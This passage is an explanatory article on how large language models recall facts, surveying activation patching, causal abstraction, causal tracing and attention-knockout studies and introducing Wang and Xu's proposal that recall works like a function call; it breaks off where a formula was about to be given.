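# Functional abstraction in how large language models recall stored knowledge

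## What it means to describe factual recall as a function

In research on large language models, factual recall means completing a prompt such as "The capital of France is" with a fact that the model learned in training. The prompt gives the subject (France) and the relation (capital of), and the model has to produce the object (Paris). The answer is not in the prompt and the model does not look it up in a database, so the model must produce it through the arithmetic it performs on the words in the prompt.

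Wang and Xu (2025), in *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, proposed that this arithmetic has the structure of a function call in a computer program. They suggest that the vectors at the relation's words define a function, the vectors at the subject's words are its argument, and a vector at the end of the prompt holds the return value, as in capital(France) = Paris. If they are right, this short expression summarizes billions of multiplications and predicts what the model will output when someone alters one part of the fact and leaves the others alone. Correct answers alone don't support the proposal, because any system that gives them computes an object from a subject and a relation. The proposal has content only as a claim about what happens inside the model.

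### From the prompt to the next word

The models discussed here are decoder-only transformers, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as the standard architecture of OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude models, although OpenAI has not disclosed the design of GPT-4 or GPT-5. Such a model first splits the prompt into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The two models that Wang and Xu examined also have 32 layers. A *state* is the vector that a model holds at one token position after one layer. If "The capital of France is" is split into five tokens,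 one per word, a 32-layer model produces 160 states. Explaining recall requires identifying which of these states matter and what they contribute.

Each layer has two sublayers. The first, attention, moves information between positions through several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head compares the state there with the states at the positions it can reach, turns the comparisons into weights, and forms a weighted sum of the information it takes from those positions. The second sublayer, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), processes each position separately. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write the MLP's output as a sum of fixed vectors, one for each neuron, each weighted by how strongly the incoming state activates its neuron. Earlier researchers had likened this to a key-value memory, in which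 the keys are the patterns that activate the neurons and the values are the fixed vectors. This comparison makes the MLPs a natural place to look for facts.

Neither sublayer replaces the state at a position. Both add to it:

state after layer *l* = state after layer *l* − 1 + attention output + MLP output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer in terms of this running sum, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the state at the final position by a matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Apart from a rescaling step, the calculation of the scores from the final state is linear, so the score of "Paris" is a sum with one term from each attention head, one from each MLP and one from the original token vector.

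A rule called the causal mask allows an attention head at a given position to draw only on that position and earlier ones. In the example, "France" comes after "capital of", so the state at "France" can contain something about capitals, but the state at "capital" cannot contain anything about France in any layer. Only the final position, "is", has access to the whole prompt. The model predicts the next word from that position, so whatever it has computed about France can affect the prediction only if it reaches "is" by the last layer.

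Word order affects what a "subject state" contains. Copying the state at "France" from "The capital of France is" may also copy the information that the question is about a capital. In "Given France, its capital is", the causal mask prevents this, but the state at "capital" can contain information about France. Wang and Xu used both orders for this reason.

### Copying states between prompts

Researchers find out what a state contributes by changing it and watching the output. The usual technique is activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Researchers first run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its internal activations. Then they run it on "The Colosseum is in", replace one activation with the saved one, let the computation continue, and measure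 how the scores of "Paris" and "Rome" change. They repeat this for every activation of interest. If a patch shifts the answer towards "Paris", the copied activation carries information that distinguishes the Louvre from the Colosseum and that later layers use.

The prompt that provides the state is the donor prompt and the one that takes it in is the receiving prompt. (The literature is not consistent here: "source" means the donor in Heimersheim and Nanda's guide and the receiving prompt in Wang and Xu's paper.)

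A patch can detect only the effects of what differs between the two prompts. Swapping the Louvre for the Colosseum isolates the subject. Changing "The Colosseum is in the city of" to "The Colosseum is in the country of" isolates the relation, and translating the prompt into Italian isolates the language. If the donor prompt replaces Angela Merkel with Joe Biden in a sentence about who leads which country, the experiment will locate components that handle the difference between the two politicians, but it will miss a component that raises the scores of all countries alike. Such a component may contribute substantially to the model's answer, "Germany".

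The direction of the copying also matters. Copying a state from a prompt that works into one that does not tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the answer, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. For example, if the answer appears only when two components are both intact, restoring just one does not bring it back, but damaging either one is enough to lose it.

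### Causal abstraction and interchange accuracy

Patching shows that a state matters, but not that it plays the role of a particular variable in a particular algorithm. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives a procedure for showing the latter. Researchers write down a simple algorithm that might explain the network's behaviour, pair each of the algorithm's variables with a place in the network, and check that intervening on a variable has the same effect on the output as intervening on the paired place.

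Their example is a network that adds three numbers. It may follow an algorithm that adds the first two, stores the partial sum, and then adds the third. For the input (1, 2, 3), the answer is 6. A donor input, (4, 5, 6), has a partial sum of 9. Replacing the algorithm's partial sum for the first input with 9 changes its answer to 9 + 3 = 12. If the network stores the partial sum in the suspected place, copying the state of that place from the donor run should also change the network's output from 6 to 12. An output of 15 would suggest that the copied state also contained the donor's third number, while an unchanged 6 would suggest that the network does not use that place for the sum. This kind of swap between two meaningful inputs is called an interchange intervention. If the network and the algorithm give the same results under these swaps for every pair of inputs and every variable, the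 algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

Requiring intervention guards against the common mistake of assuming that a network uses any information that can be read from its states. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to extract some piece of information from a state, can succeed even when the network doesn't use that information, and Geiger and colleagues constructed a network in which this happens. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, likewise urge care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network. Even if a probe can read "France" from a state, that state may not be an argument to any function.

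In the general theory that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, developed, an alignment gives each variable of the algorithm its own group of network variables and a rule for translating their numerical values into values of that variable. Everything else in the network goes into a leftover group. An abstraction may therefore ignore most of the network, provided that it still predicts the results of the matched interventions. The measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy, or interchange accuracy for short:

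interchange accuracy = swaps after which network and algorithm give the same output ÷ all swaps tested

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) treats interchange accuracy as the degree to which an abstraction holds, and describes a score of 100% as unlikely for a network trained on a complex real task. Correct answers don't guarantee a high score, because a network can produce them without fully following the proposed algorithm. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example with two true-or-false inputs and a proposed algorithm with two intermediate variables. The network is right on all four possible inputs. There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two variables to swap for each pair, which makes 32 swaps. The network's output differs from the algorithm's in six of them, so the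 interchange accuracy is 81.25%.

For factual recall, the algorithm is *o* = *r*(*s*), where *s* is the subject, *r* is the relation and *o* is the object. For example, the donor prompt could be "The currency of Japan is" and the receiving prompt could be "The capital of France is".

| State copied from the donor | What the algorithm computes | Predicted completion |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | capital(Japan) | Tokyo |
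| Relation | currency(France) | euro |
| Object | the donor's return value | yen |
| Subject and relation | currency(Japan) | yen |

"Tokyo" and "euro" are the most informative predictions, because neither prompt produces them without patching. After a subject swap, "Paris" would mean that the patch had not changed the answer, and "yen" would mean that the copied state contained the relation, or the finished answer, as well as Japan. The object swap is a much weaker test of the theory. At the last layer it must give "yen", since the model computes its prediction from the state that the experimenter has replaced. It is informative only in earlier layers, where the rest of the prompt could still change the answer back to "Paris". Copying subject and relation together tests whether the two parts can combine in a different prompt, but if the copied states cover nearly everything that distinguishes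 the prompts, almost any theory would also predict "yen".

A subject swap can fail merely because the model does not know the new fact, such as the capital of Japan. Wang and Xu therefore kept only facts that their models recalled correctly, and scored each swap against the model's own answer to the rewritten text, in this example "The capital of Japan is".

### Localized, separable, and in the right roles

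The functional description bundles together three claims, and evidence for one of them need not be evidence for the rest.

Localization is the claim that each part of the fact has its own identifiable states: the subject at the subject's tokens and the relation at the relation's tokens, both in the earlier layers, and the object at the final position in the later layers. The claim would be false if a model spread each part over many positions and layers. It could also be true for only part of the computation. Summarizing earlier work, *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes attention carrying relation information to later positions, so "the relation state" might mean a state at "capital" in an early layer or a state at "is" in a later one. An experimenter who swaps states at the wrong position or layer will miss it. Redundancy can also hide a component.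 Heimersheim and Nanda mention backup heads that compensate when an experimenter disables another head, and cite a study in which the backup made up about 70% of the lost effect.

Separability is the claim that an experimenter can exchange one part without disturbing another. A fact can be localized without being separable. The state at "France" has a known location, but in "The capital of France is" it may blend the country with the question. Parts of a blended state can still be separable. The method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* rotates the coordinates of a state and swaps only some of the new ones, so it can exchange one variable without the other when both share a vector but occupy different directions in it. A failed swap of the whole state is therefore weaker evidence against separability than it looks.

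The remaining claim is that the relation acts as a function, with the subject as its argument and the object as its return value. This claim gives the description its name and is by far the hardest to establish. In a table with countries down the side and relations along the top, one can find France's capital by choosing the column for capitals and going down to France, by choosing the row for France and going across to capitals, or by looking up the cell for the pair. In symbols, these are *r*(*s*), *s*(*r*) and *f*(*s*, *r*). All three give the same entry for every cell, so they give the same four predictions in the worked example: Tokyo, euro, yen, yen. High interchange accuracy is good evidence that a model has separable states for subject and relation, but it cannot by itself establish that the relation, rather than the subject, is the function.

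### Four ways of combining a subject and a relation

Choosing between such readings takes evidence about how the answer comes into being, beyond whether it is correct. Four descriptions are in competition.

In the strict functional description, the relation supplies an operation that later layers apply to the subject's state. The state for France doesn't have to contain Paris already, as long as it contains enough about France for the operation to produce it. A relation state taken from a question about Japan should then transfer to France, Peru and countries not used in the experiment that identified it. If the operation is simple enough, a researcher should also be able to estimate it from some subjects and test it on others.

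The oldest alternative treats the subject as a record with many fields, from which the relation selects one. A programmer would write France.capital instead of capital(France). In the version that *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) summarizes from earlier studies, the early MLP layers look up all the facts the model has about a subject at once and store them at the subject's last token, before the relation has any effect. This step is called subject enrichment. If recall depends mainly on this step, then "Paris" should already be present in the state for France when the question is about its currency, and the relation should mostly affect which contents reach the final position. The lookup has to happen without the relation in prompts like "The Colosseum is in the country of", where the subject comes first, but in "The capital of France is" the causal mask allows the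 relation to influence what the model looks up.

*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) found something like field selection in the recall of facts whose correct object depends on a stated year. In four open-weight models, the relation changed how much different attention heads took from the subject's last token, and what relation-sensitive heads took from that token was important for predictions the models had originally got right. This finding fits a description of recall as reading from a record, but it is less decisive against describing recall as a function, because a relation that reconfigures a set of heads is also, in a loose sense, specifying an operation.

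In a joint lookup, the model responds to the pair (France, capital) as a single key, without a separate operation or record. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a hypothetical circuit in which an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that responds to the combination raises the score of "Prize". Neither word has this effect alone, and it would be odd to call "Peace" a function that returns "Prize" when applied to "Nobel". *Tasklets* (2026), a benchmark of small artificial tasks for comparing model architectures, includes keys of this sort. For example, a model must recognize the whole two-token key 7, 3 to return its value, 8. That task gives the keys and values in the prompt, whereas facts such as the capital of France correspond to the benchmark's memorization category, in which the model learns a fixed mapping during training.

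A joint lookup can pass the swap test if the new pair is also in the store, because copying Japan into the capital question then retrieves the entry for Japan's capital. But it doesn't generalize. Every pair needs its own entry, and the entry for France's capital doesn't help find Japan's. If a model worked this way, we would expect many neurons specific to single facts and little sign of a capital-of operation that works across subjects.

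According to the last description, the subject and the relation each add to the scores of possible answers, and the answer with the highest total wins. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "France" adds 3 points to "Paris", "euro" and "French", and that "capital of" adds 3 points to "Paris", "Tokyo" and "Ottawa". "Paris" ends up with 6 points and the rest with 3, without the relation being applied to the subject as a function. If Japan, which favours "Tokyo" and "yen", replaces France, "Tokyo" wins. If the subject is still France but the relation is "currency of", "euro" wins. The additive description therefore passes the same tests as the function.

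Since every score in a transformer is a sum of component outputs, additivity has to mean more than that if it is to be a discovery. Chughtai and colleagues require that several components contribute to the correct answer independently, that their effects on the whole range of possible outputs differ in kind, and that they reinforce one another on the correct answer even where no single one of them would have put it on top. In its pure form the idea can be written as

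score(*o*) = *a*(*s*, *o*) + *b*(*r*, *o*)

with no term that depends on subject and relation together. The lift that "capital of" gives to "Paris" must then be the same whether the prompt is about France or Japan. A function makes no such promise: what capital-of contributes ought to depend on what it is applied to.

The additive description also predicts that some heads will promote answers that don't fit the whole prompt, and Chughtai and colleagues found such heads, mainly in Pythia-2.8b. Some, which they call subject heads, extract an attribute of the subject whatever the question is. One of them still promotes "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads promote many countries, or many sports, largely regardless of the subject. Mixed heads combine contributions from the subject's tokens and the relation's tokens, but these contributions are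 less independent because information about the subject has often already spread to the relation's tokens. A subject swap would miss much of what the relation heads do because, as with Merkel and Biden, they contribute nearly the same thing in both prompts.

A single model may well combine several of these mechanisms. The study of dated facts found two routes, one through the subject's state and one in which the final position receives the year directly and the MLPs there turn it into a preference for the right object. The contributions of the two routes were additive, and the models used both for most questions. The balance between the routes varied from question to question in much the same way across the four models.

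## How earlier studies traced facts through attention heads and MLPs

Before Wang and Xu compared recall to a function call, researchers had mostly studied which attention heads and MLPs produce the answer. They began with the MLPs, which hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, and later studied how a fact gets from the subject's tokens to the end of the prompt. Some terms in the functional description, such as "argument" and "function application", come from these earlier studies.

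### MLPs as memories

For an incoming state *x*, and leaving out constant terms, the sum that earlier researchers likened to a key-value memory is

MLP(*x*) = *f*(*x* · *k*₁) *v*₁ + *f*(*x* · *k*₂) *v*₂ + …

Here *k* is a neuron's key, *v* is its value and *f* is a simple nonlinear function. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) tested whether people can interpret these keys and values. They sampled ten keys from each layer of a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, collected the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly, and had graduate students look for recurring patterns. The students found at least one pattern for each of the 160 keys. The patterns in the lower nine layers were mostly superficial, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes", while more keys in the upper layers responded to a topic,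 such as television shows.

The values were harder to interpret. For each neuron, the researchers compared the word that the value favoured most with the word that followed the passage that most strongly activated the key. In the lower ten layers, the two words almost never matched. In higher layers, they matched for as many as 3.5% of neurons, a small share but thousands of times the rate expected by chance. A typical passage also activated hundreds of neurons in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's combined output favoured a word that no single neuron favoured. So even if an MLP is a memory, its output blends many entries. Even so, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still gives knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of the MLP.

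In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for neurons that express individual facts, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. They studied BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in blanks using the words on both sides. To score a neuron, they raised its activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps, measured at each step how sensitive the probability of the correct answer was to that activation, and added up the results. They then kept only the neurons that scored highly for several differently worded prompts about the same fact, to discard those that merely respond to wording.

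This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, out of 36,864. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. Changing neurons chosen only for being highly active had almost no effect. Dai and colleagues adjusted their selection threshold until the average lay between two and five neurons, so the small number is partly a result of their method. The correct answer kept about 70% of its probability on average without these "knowledge neurons", so recall must also depend on other components.

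These neurons were far more active on texts that mentioned both subject and object, with the object blanked out, than on texts that mentioned only the subject. A joint lookup, with the pair (Ireland, capital) as the key, would produce this result. However, Dai and colleagues examined neurons only at the blank and found them mostly in the top layers, where almost any theory would expect information about the subject and the relation to be already combined.

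### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, compared all positions and layers of a model. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching in which the receiving prompt is a damaged copy of the donor prompt. It takes three runs. In the clean run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the researchers save every state. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the initial vectors of "The Space Needle", which makes the subject hard to recognize and lowers the probability of "Seattle". They then repeat the corrupted run with one state restored to its clean value. The resulting gain is the indirect effect of that state:

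indirect effect = P(Seattle) with the state restored − P(Seattle) in the corrupted run

In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring a single state, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. This was surprising because that state is so far from the output, in both layers and words. Late states at the final position also had large effects, as expected.

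Most of the effect came through MLPs. Restoring MLP outputs at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues also restored a state while holding the MLPs above it at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, whereas states in higher layers kept most of theirs, so the answer must depend on what the MLPs in between do to the subject. Holding attention at its corrupted values instead produced no such contrast. Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle-layer MLPs take an encoding of the subject and output what the model has memorized about it, and that attention in high layers copies the result to the prompt's last token. They supported this by rewriting MLP weights to change individual facts, although Hase and colleagues later changed facts by editing weights elsewhere.

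Causal tracing reveals more about where the decisive state is than about what it contains. The noise removes everything about the Space Needle at once, so restoring the state could bring the answer back whether it contains "Seattle", a range of facts about the tower, or just enough to identify it. The method also cannot locate the relation, because the words "is in downtown" stay intact in all three runs.

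### Enriching the subject and extracting the object

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how information reaches the final position. Information about the subject can get there only through attention, so they cut attention links and measured the effect on the answer, a technique called attention knockout. To cut a link, they set a head's score for two positions to minus infinity, which made the link's weight exactly zero, and the head divided its attention among the remaining positions.

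They applied this to about 1,200 correctly completed prompts in each of two models, GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer GPT-J. They cut each link in nine adjacent layers of GPT-2 XL or five of GPT-J, because information blocked in only one layer might cross in the next. Cutting the final position off from the subject's tokens lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, with the largest drops in the middle-to-upper layers. Cutting it off from the other tokens lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, and the critical layers were earlier. This order held whether the relation's words came before or after the subject in the text. If we count every token outside the subject as part of the relation, as the study does, the final position receives the relation first and the subject later.

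Geva and colleagues used the *logit lens* to see what the subject's state contains by then. This method converts a state from an intermediate layer into word scores, the way the model itself converts the state after its last layer. For the subject "Iron Man", the top-scoring words at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". For each subject, they then measured the share of the top 50 words that also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. At the subject's last token, this share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For the average of the subject's initial token vectors, it was only about 4% in GPT-2 XL and 12% in GPT-J.

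Cancelling the early MLPs' output at that token, ten layers at a time, reduced the share in GPT-2 XL by about 88%, while cancelling attention reduced it by less than 30%. This is the main evidence for subject enrichment, and it traces the attributes to lower MLPs than the middle ones Meng and colleagues had emphasized. But the measure counts associations, which may not be facts. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top words included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

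Geva and colleagues then looked for where the model picks one attribute out of the many. They examined what attention added to the final position in each layer, and recorded an extraction whenever the top word of that addition was the model's eventual answer. This happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL, compared with 31.3% for the MLPs. When they blocked the final position's access to the subject's tokens, attention's rate fell to 30.2%. Giving the heads subject states from early layers, before enrichment was complete, lowered the rate by up to half. Substituting early states at the other positions lowered it less, which suggests that the relation's words need little processing before the model can use them.

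These results support describing a subject as a record with many fields, but the record is less complete than that word suggests. In the subject's state, the object ranked about 1,000th on average in a vocabulary of about 50,000, whereas an extraction is defined as a case where the object ranks first in the attention output. The object can rank near the top for many prompts despite such an average, but the average still shows that the heads often do more than copy a finished answer. For 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, the researchers found a head whose weights alone place the object among the ten strongest associations of one of the subject's tokens. If the relation activates such a head, and the head's weights help take the model from France to Paris, then the relation has selected an operation as well as a field.

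In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda and colleagues tried to work out, neuron by neuron, how the enrichment step looks up facts. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) adapts an idealized example from their work, using the prompt "Michael Jordan plays". In this example, an attention head copies "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". An MLP neuron there responds strongly only when both names are present, and its value vector adds "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player" to the state. A second head carries these attributes to the position of "plays".

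In practice, models represent many more features than they have neurons, so a feature is typically spread over many neurons and a neuron takes part in many features. Beckmann argues that the lookup still works under this arrangement, called superposition, because a weight matrix can link one direction in the space of states to another just as it can link one neuron to another. But superposition makes the link hard to find by examining individual neurons, so a researcher can't expect to find one neuron for Michael Jordan and read his attributes off its weights.

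### Carrying the subject to the end of the prompt

Other researchers located the decisive step at the final position. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, studied models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters on tasks such as naming capitals and forming past tenses. According to the summary by Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, the logit lens at the final position first ranks the country highest, then ranks its capital highest in later layers. Merullo and colleagues compared the appearance of "France" to forming the argument of an implicit function, get_capital(X), and the change to "Paris" to applying the function.

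"Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic" reports that when a model goes from a country to its capital, a key part of the change amounts to adding a vector, usually the output of an MLP. The title refers to an older discovery about word vectors, in which the step from Poland to Warsaw is roughly the same as the step from China to Beijing. The model used this mechanism for answers it had to retrieve from its training, but not for answers it could take from the prompt.

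Lv and colleagues investigated which components form the argument and which apply the function. Their most detailed experiments used GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers (numbered 0 to 11) of 12 heads each. They filled 15 phrasings of "the capital of X is" with 15 countries. For each component, they then replaced its activation with the average over all these prompts, which removes information specific to one country. Two heads, one in layer 9 and one in layer 10, stood out for their positive effect on the answer. Both attended mainly to the country's token, and the more they attended to it, the more strongly their output pointed towards the country's name. Lv and colleagues concluded that these heads pass the argument to the final position.

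At that position, "France" became noticeable in layer 9 and "Paris" overtook it in layer 10, during the MLP's step. Yet the logit lens showed neither word in the MLP's own output. To explain how such an output could change the answer, Lv and colleagues approximated it as a weighted sum of what was already in the residual stream, plus a fixed vector *c*:

MLP output ≈ *c* + (weight × output of each head, summed) + (weight × incoming state)

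Replacing the real MLP outputs with the approximations hardly changed the average score of the correct capital. In layer 9, the head that carries the country received the largest positive weight and most other heads received negative ones, so the researchers interpreted that MLP as making the country stand out from the rest. The weight was only 0.08, however, so "amplifies" may be a strong word. In layer 10, the vector *c* pointed almost exactly from the country towards the capital within the plane defined by the output vectors for "France" and "Paris", with a cosine of 0.946, where 1 would mean the same direction. Adding *c* therefore turns the state from "France" towards "Paris", which Lv and colleagues identified with applying get_capital.

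The vector *c* acts as a function only in a limited sense. The regression fits a single *c* for all the countries, so it promotes the same words whatever the country is. It can favour capitals over countries, but it cannot select Paris for France and Tokyo for Japan. The test did not examine that selection, because a plane containing only "France" and "Paris" leaves out every other capital. The information that singles out Paris must come from elsewhere in the residual stream. One likely source is the layer-9 head, since Lv and colleagues found that its weights produce some correct capitals even from a country's initial token vector. They describe this as partial function application. In the additive description, *c* would be a contribution from the relation alone, raising "Paris", "Tokyo" and "Ottawa" together.

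Lv and colleagues disagree with Geva and colleagues about what attention heads move from the subject's tokens to the final position. According to Geva and colleagues, it is usually the object. Early MLPs add attributes to the subject's state, and heads extract "Paris" from it. According to Lv and colleagues, the heads deliver mainly "France", and a late MLP completes the step to "Paris". The two accounts therefore place the lookup at different positions and depths. They also give the relation a different role. For Geva and colleagues, it forms a query that selects from the subject's attributes, while for Lv and colleagues, it governs how the subject is changed after reaching the final position.

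The extraction rates cannot settle this, because the figure of 31.3% for MLPs may be too low. Geva and colleagues credited an MLP with an extraction only if the answer was the top word in its output. The layer-10 MLP in GPT-2 small would probably fail that test, since its output is nearly perpendicular to the vectors for both the country and the capital, even though adding it puts the capital ahead. The evidence for get_capital, meanwhile, comes mainly from one relation in a small model. Lv and colleagues report that the interpretation generally holds for a second relation, between products and their developers, and for models up to the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, but Geva and colleagues sampled a much broader set of facts. The layer-9 head suggests that both accounts can be true, because a single head can deliver the country along with a first approximation of its capital.

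### Contributions that add up

Chughtai and colleagues' additive account makes room for several mechanisms at once. It rests on a way of dividing up a head's output that *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* later adapted. Because a head's output is a weighted sum over positions, its effect on the score of a word is also a sum, with one term per position:

head's effect on "Paris" = Σ over positions (attention weight on the position × effect of the information taken from it)

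Chughtai and colleagues told subject heads, relation heads and mixed heads apart by measuring how much of each head's contribution to an answer came from each word in the prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head gives "France" a weight of 0.6 and "capital" a weight of 0.3, and that the information from either word would add 5 points to the score for "Paris" at full weight. The head then adds 4.5 points, 3 from "France" and 1.5 from "capital".

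Under the additive account, what Geva and colleagues identified as extraction could be the combined effect of several heads, none of which retrieves the answer alone. They examined the combined attention output of a layer, which is a sum over all its heads. If one head promotes several facts about France and another promotes many capitals, "Paris" can rank first in that sum because both heads promote it, even though neither has selected the capital of France.

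The division by position has its own weakness because it treats the attention weights as fixed. The weight on "France" depends on the state at the final position, which contains the relation by the upper layers. If a question about currency reduced the weight from 0.6 to 0.1, the contribution labelled "France" would shrink from 3 points to 0.5, so it would not be independent of the relation. The head that still promotes "basketball" when the question is about Michael Jordan's country is strong evidence of independence, because its contribution persisted when the relation changed. For heads without such a test, a sum over positions may hide an interaction between subject and relation.

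### Different components in different models

Much of this evidence comes from GPT-2, GPT-J and other models of the period. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing on 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using samples of 100 facts that the models recalled correctly. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, restoring early MLPs at the subject's last token had larger effects than restoring attention, much as Meng and colleagues had found. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, restoring the early attention layers had the larger effects.

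The next experiment suggested the opposite. Choe and colleagues restored a state while holding one type of sublayer at its corrupted values in the layers where that type's effects were most concentrated, then measured how much of the restoration effect disappeared.

| Model | Loss with MLPs held corrupted | Loss with attention held corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89% | 11% |
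| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 84% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 84% | 0% |

By this measure, MLPs matter far more in all four models, and attention matters least in the two where it had seemed most important. Choe and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the method, since information blocked in one attention layer can take another route. They therefore set to zero the output of either attention or the MLPs at the subject's last token in five consecutive layers. They then counted how many of the model's top 50 words were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Removing early attention caused a substantial drop in the two Qwen-based models. They conclude that early attention contributes more to recall than MLPs do in such models.

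The evidence that the families differ is stronger than the evidence for that ranking. Alternative routes may explain attention's low scores in the table, but the losses from the MLPs still need an explanation. Counting words related to a subject measures enrichment, not whether the model gives the right object. Other models also fit this pattern less well. Removing early attention clearly reduced the count in LLaMA-3.2-3B, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model built on Qwen gave inconsistent results.

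Choe and colleagues found that the pattern in the restoration experiment persisted when the subject was a single token, so attention in Qwen must do more than assemble names of several tokens, such as "Michael Jordan". They also compared the models' MLP width, number of heads, type of attention and vocabulary size, but none of these consistently predicted where recall was concentrated.

Even if models use different components for the same job, causal abstraction allows one description in terms of subject, relation and object to apply to all of them. Similarly, capital("France") can return the same answer whether the function uses a lookup table or a chain of if-statements. A functional description that held for both GPT-2 and Qwen would predict the effect of changing the subject in either model, which a list of important MLPs in GPT-2 could not do.

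This freedom has drawbacks. When researchers swap the subject from France to Japan, the extraction account and the get_capital account both predict "Tokyo", so a successful swap would not show which is right. The shared description would also explain less than it seemed to if researchers had to search each new model for the states that make the swaps work. It would be strongest if swaps worked at the same kinds of positions, at comparable depths, in every architecture.

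### From components to roles

Tracing components can exclude some theories of recall. The knockout results are hard to reconcile with a theory in which the model leaves the subject's tokens unprocessed and recalls the fact entirely at the final position. The order in which information about the relation and the subject reaches that position also limits when any component could apply one to the other. Experimenters can also use tracing to decide where to look for a subject state or a relation state. Tracing is much weaker evidence for what a component does, because a component can have a large effect on the answer without representing any part of the fact. In the final layer of GPT-2 small, Lv and colleagues found heads that add frequent words such as "and", and an MLP that pushes the state towards an average word. Suppressing both raised the probability of the correct capital from 5.53% to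 25.93%. These components make the model less confident and have no evident role in connecting France with Paris.

The mathematics of a layer doesn't settle its role either. Beckmann points out that one can read the same matrix multiplication in two ways, with identical numerical results. In the first reading, each output feature combines many inputs, and the weights specify a pattern to detect. In the second, each input feature retrieves a stored set of outputs, and the weights specify what to recall. He suggests telling them apart by how far a single input dominates the weights leading to an output feature, but offers this as a proposal for others to test. Until such a test succeeds, calling an MLP a memory or a function remains partly a choice of description.

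The largest gap in these experiments is that none of them replaced one relation with another. Causal tracing damages the subject and leaves the relation alone, and the capital experiments in GPT-2 small changed the country while every prompt asked for a capital. Attention knockout does affect the relation, but only by blocking it. All these designs measure how far the model's preference for the right answer falls or recovers. If blocking the relation's words makes "Paris" less likely, the answer depends on them, but they could be supplying an operation to apply to France, a field to select or a general preference for capitals. The functional description more specifically implies that inserting a relation state from a question about currencies would change the answer about France to "euro", which cannot be tested by measuring only how likely "Paris" is after the damage.

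## Swapping subject, relation and object states between questions

Wang and Xu replaced one relation with another by copying relation states between questions. They also copied subject states, both alone and together with relation states, and checked in each case whether the model then gave the answer that the functional description predicts. They posted the paper as a preprint on 20 April 2025. Its record lists a single version and no journal or conference, so it has apparently not been peer reviewed.

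The experiments used Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, two open-weight models from 2023. Each model has 32 layers, which Wang and Xu number from 0 to 31. They took the facts from an existing collection covering 26 relations and put each question in two word orders, "The capital of France is" (relation first) and "Given France, its capital is" (subject first). They kept a fact only if the model completed both correctly.

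### Finding the states with noise

Before swapping anything, they had to decide which states to treat as the subject, the relation and the object. They extended causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues had applied to the subject alone, by adding noise to the subject's words, the relation's words or both before restoring one state at a time. If *s*\* and *r*\* stand for the damaged subject and relation, the three scores of a state *h* are

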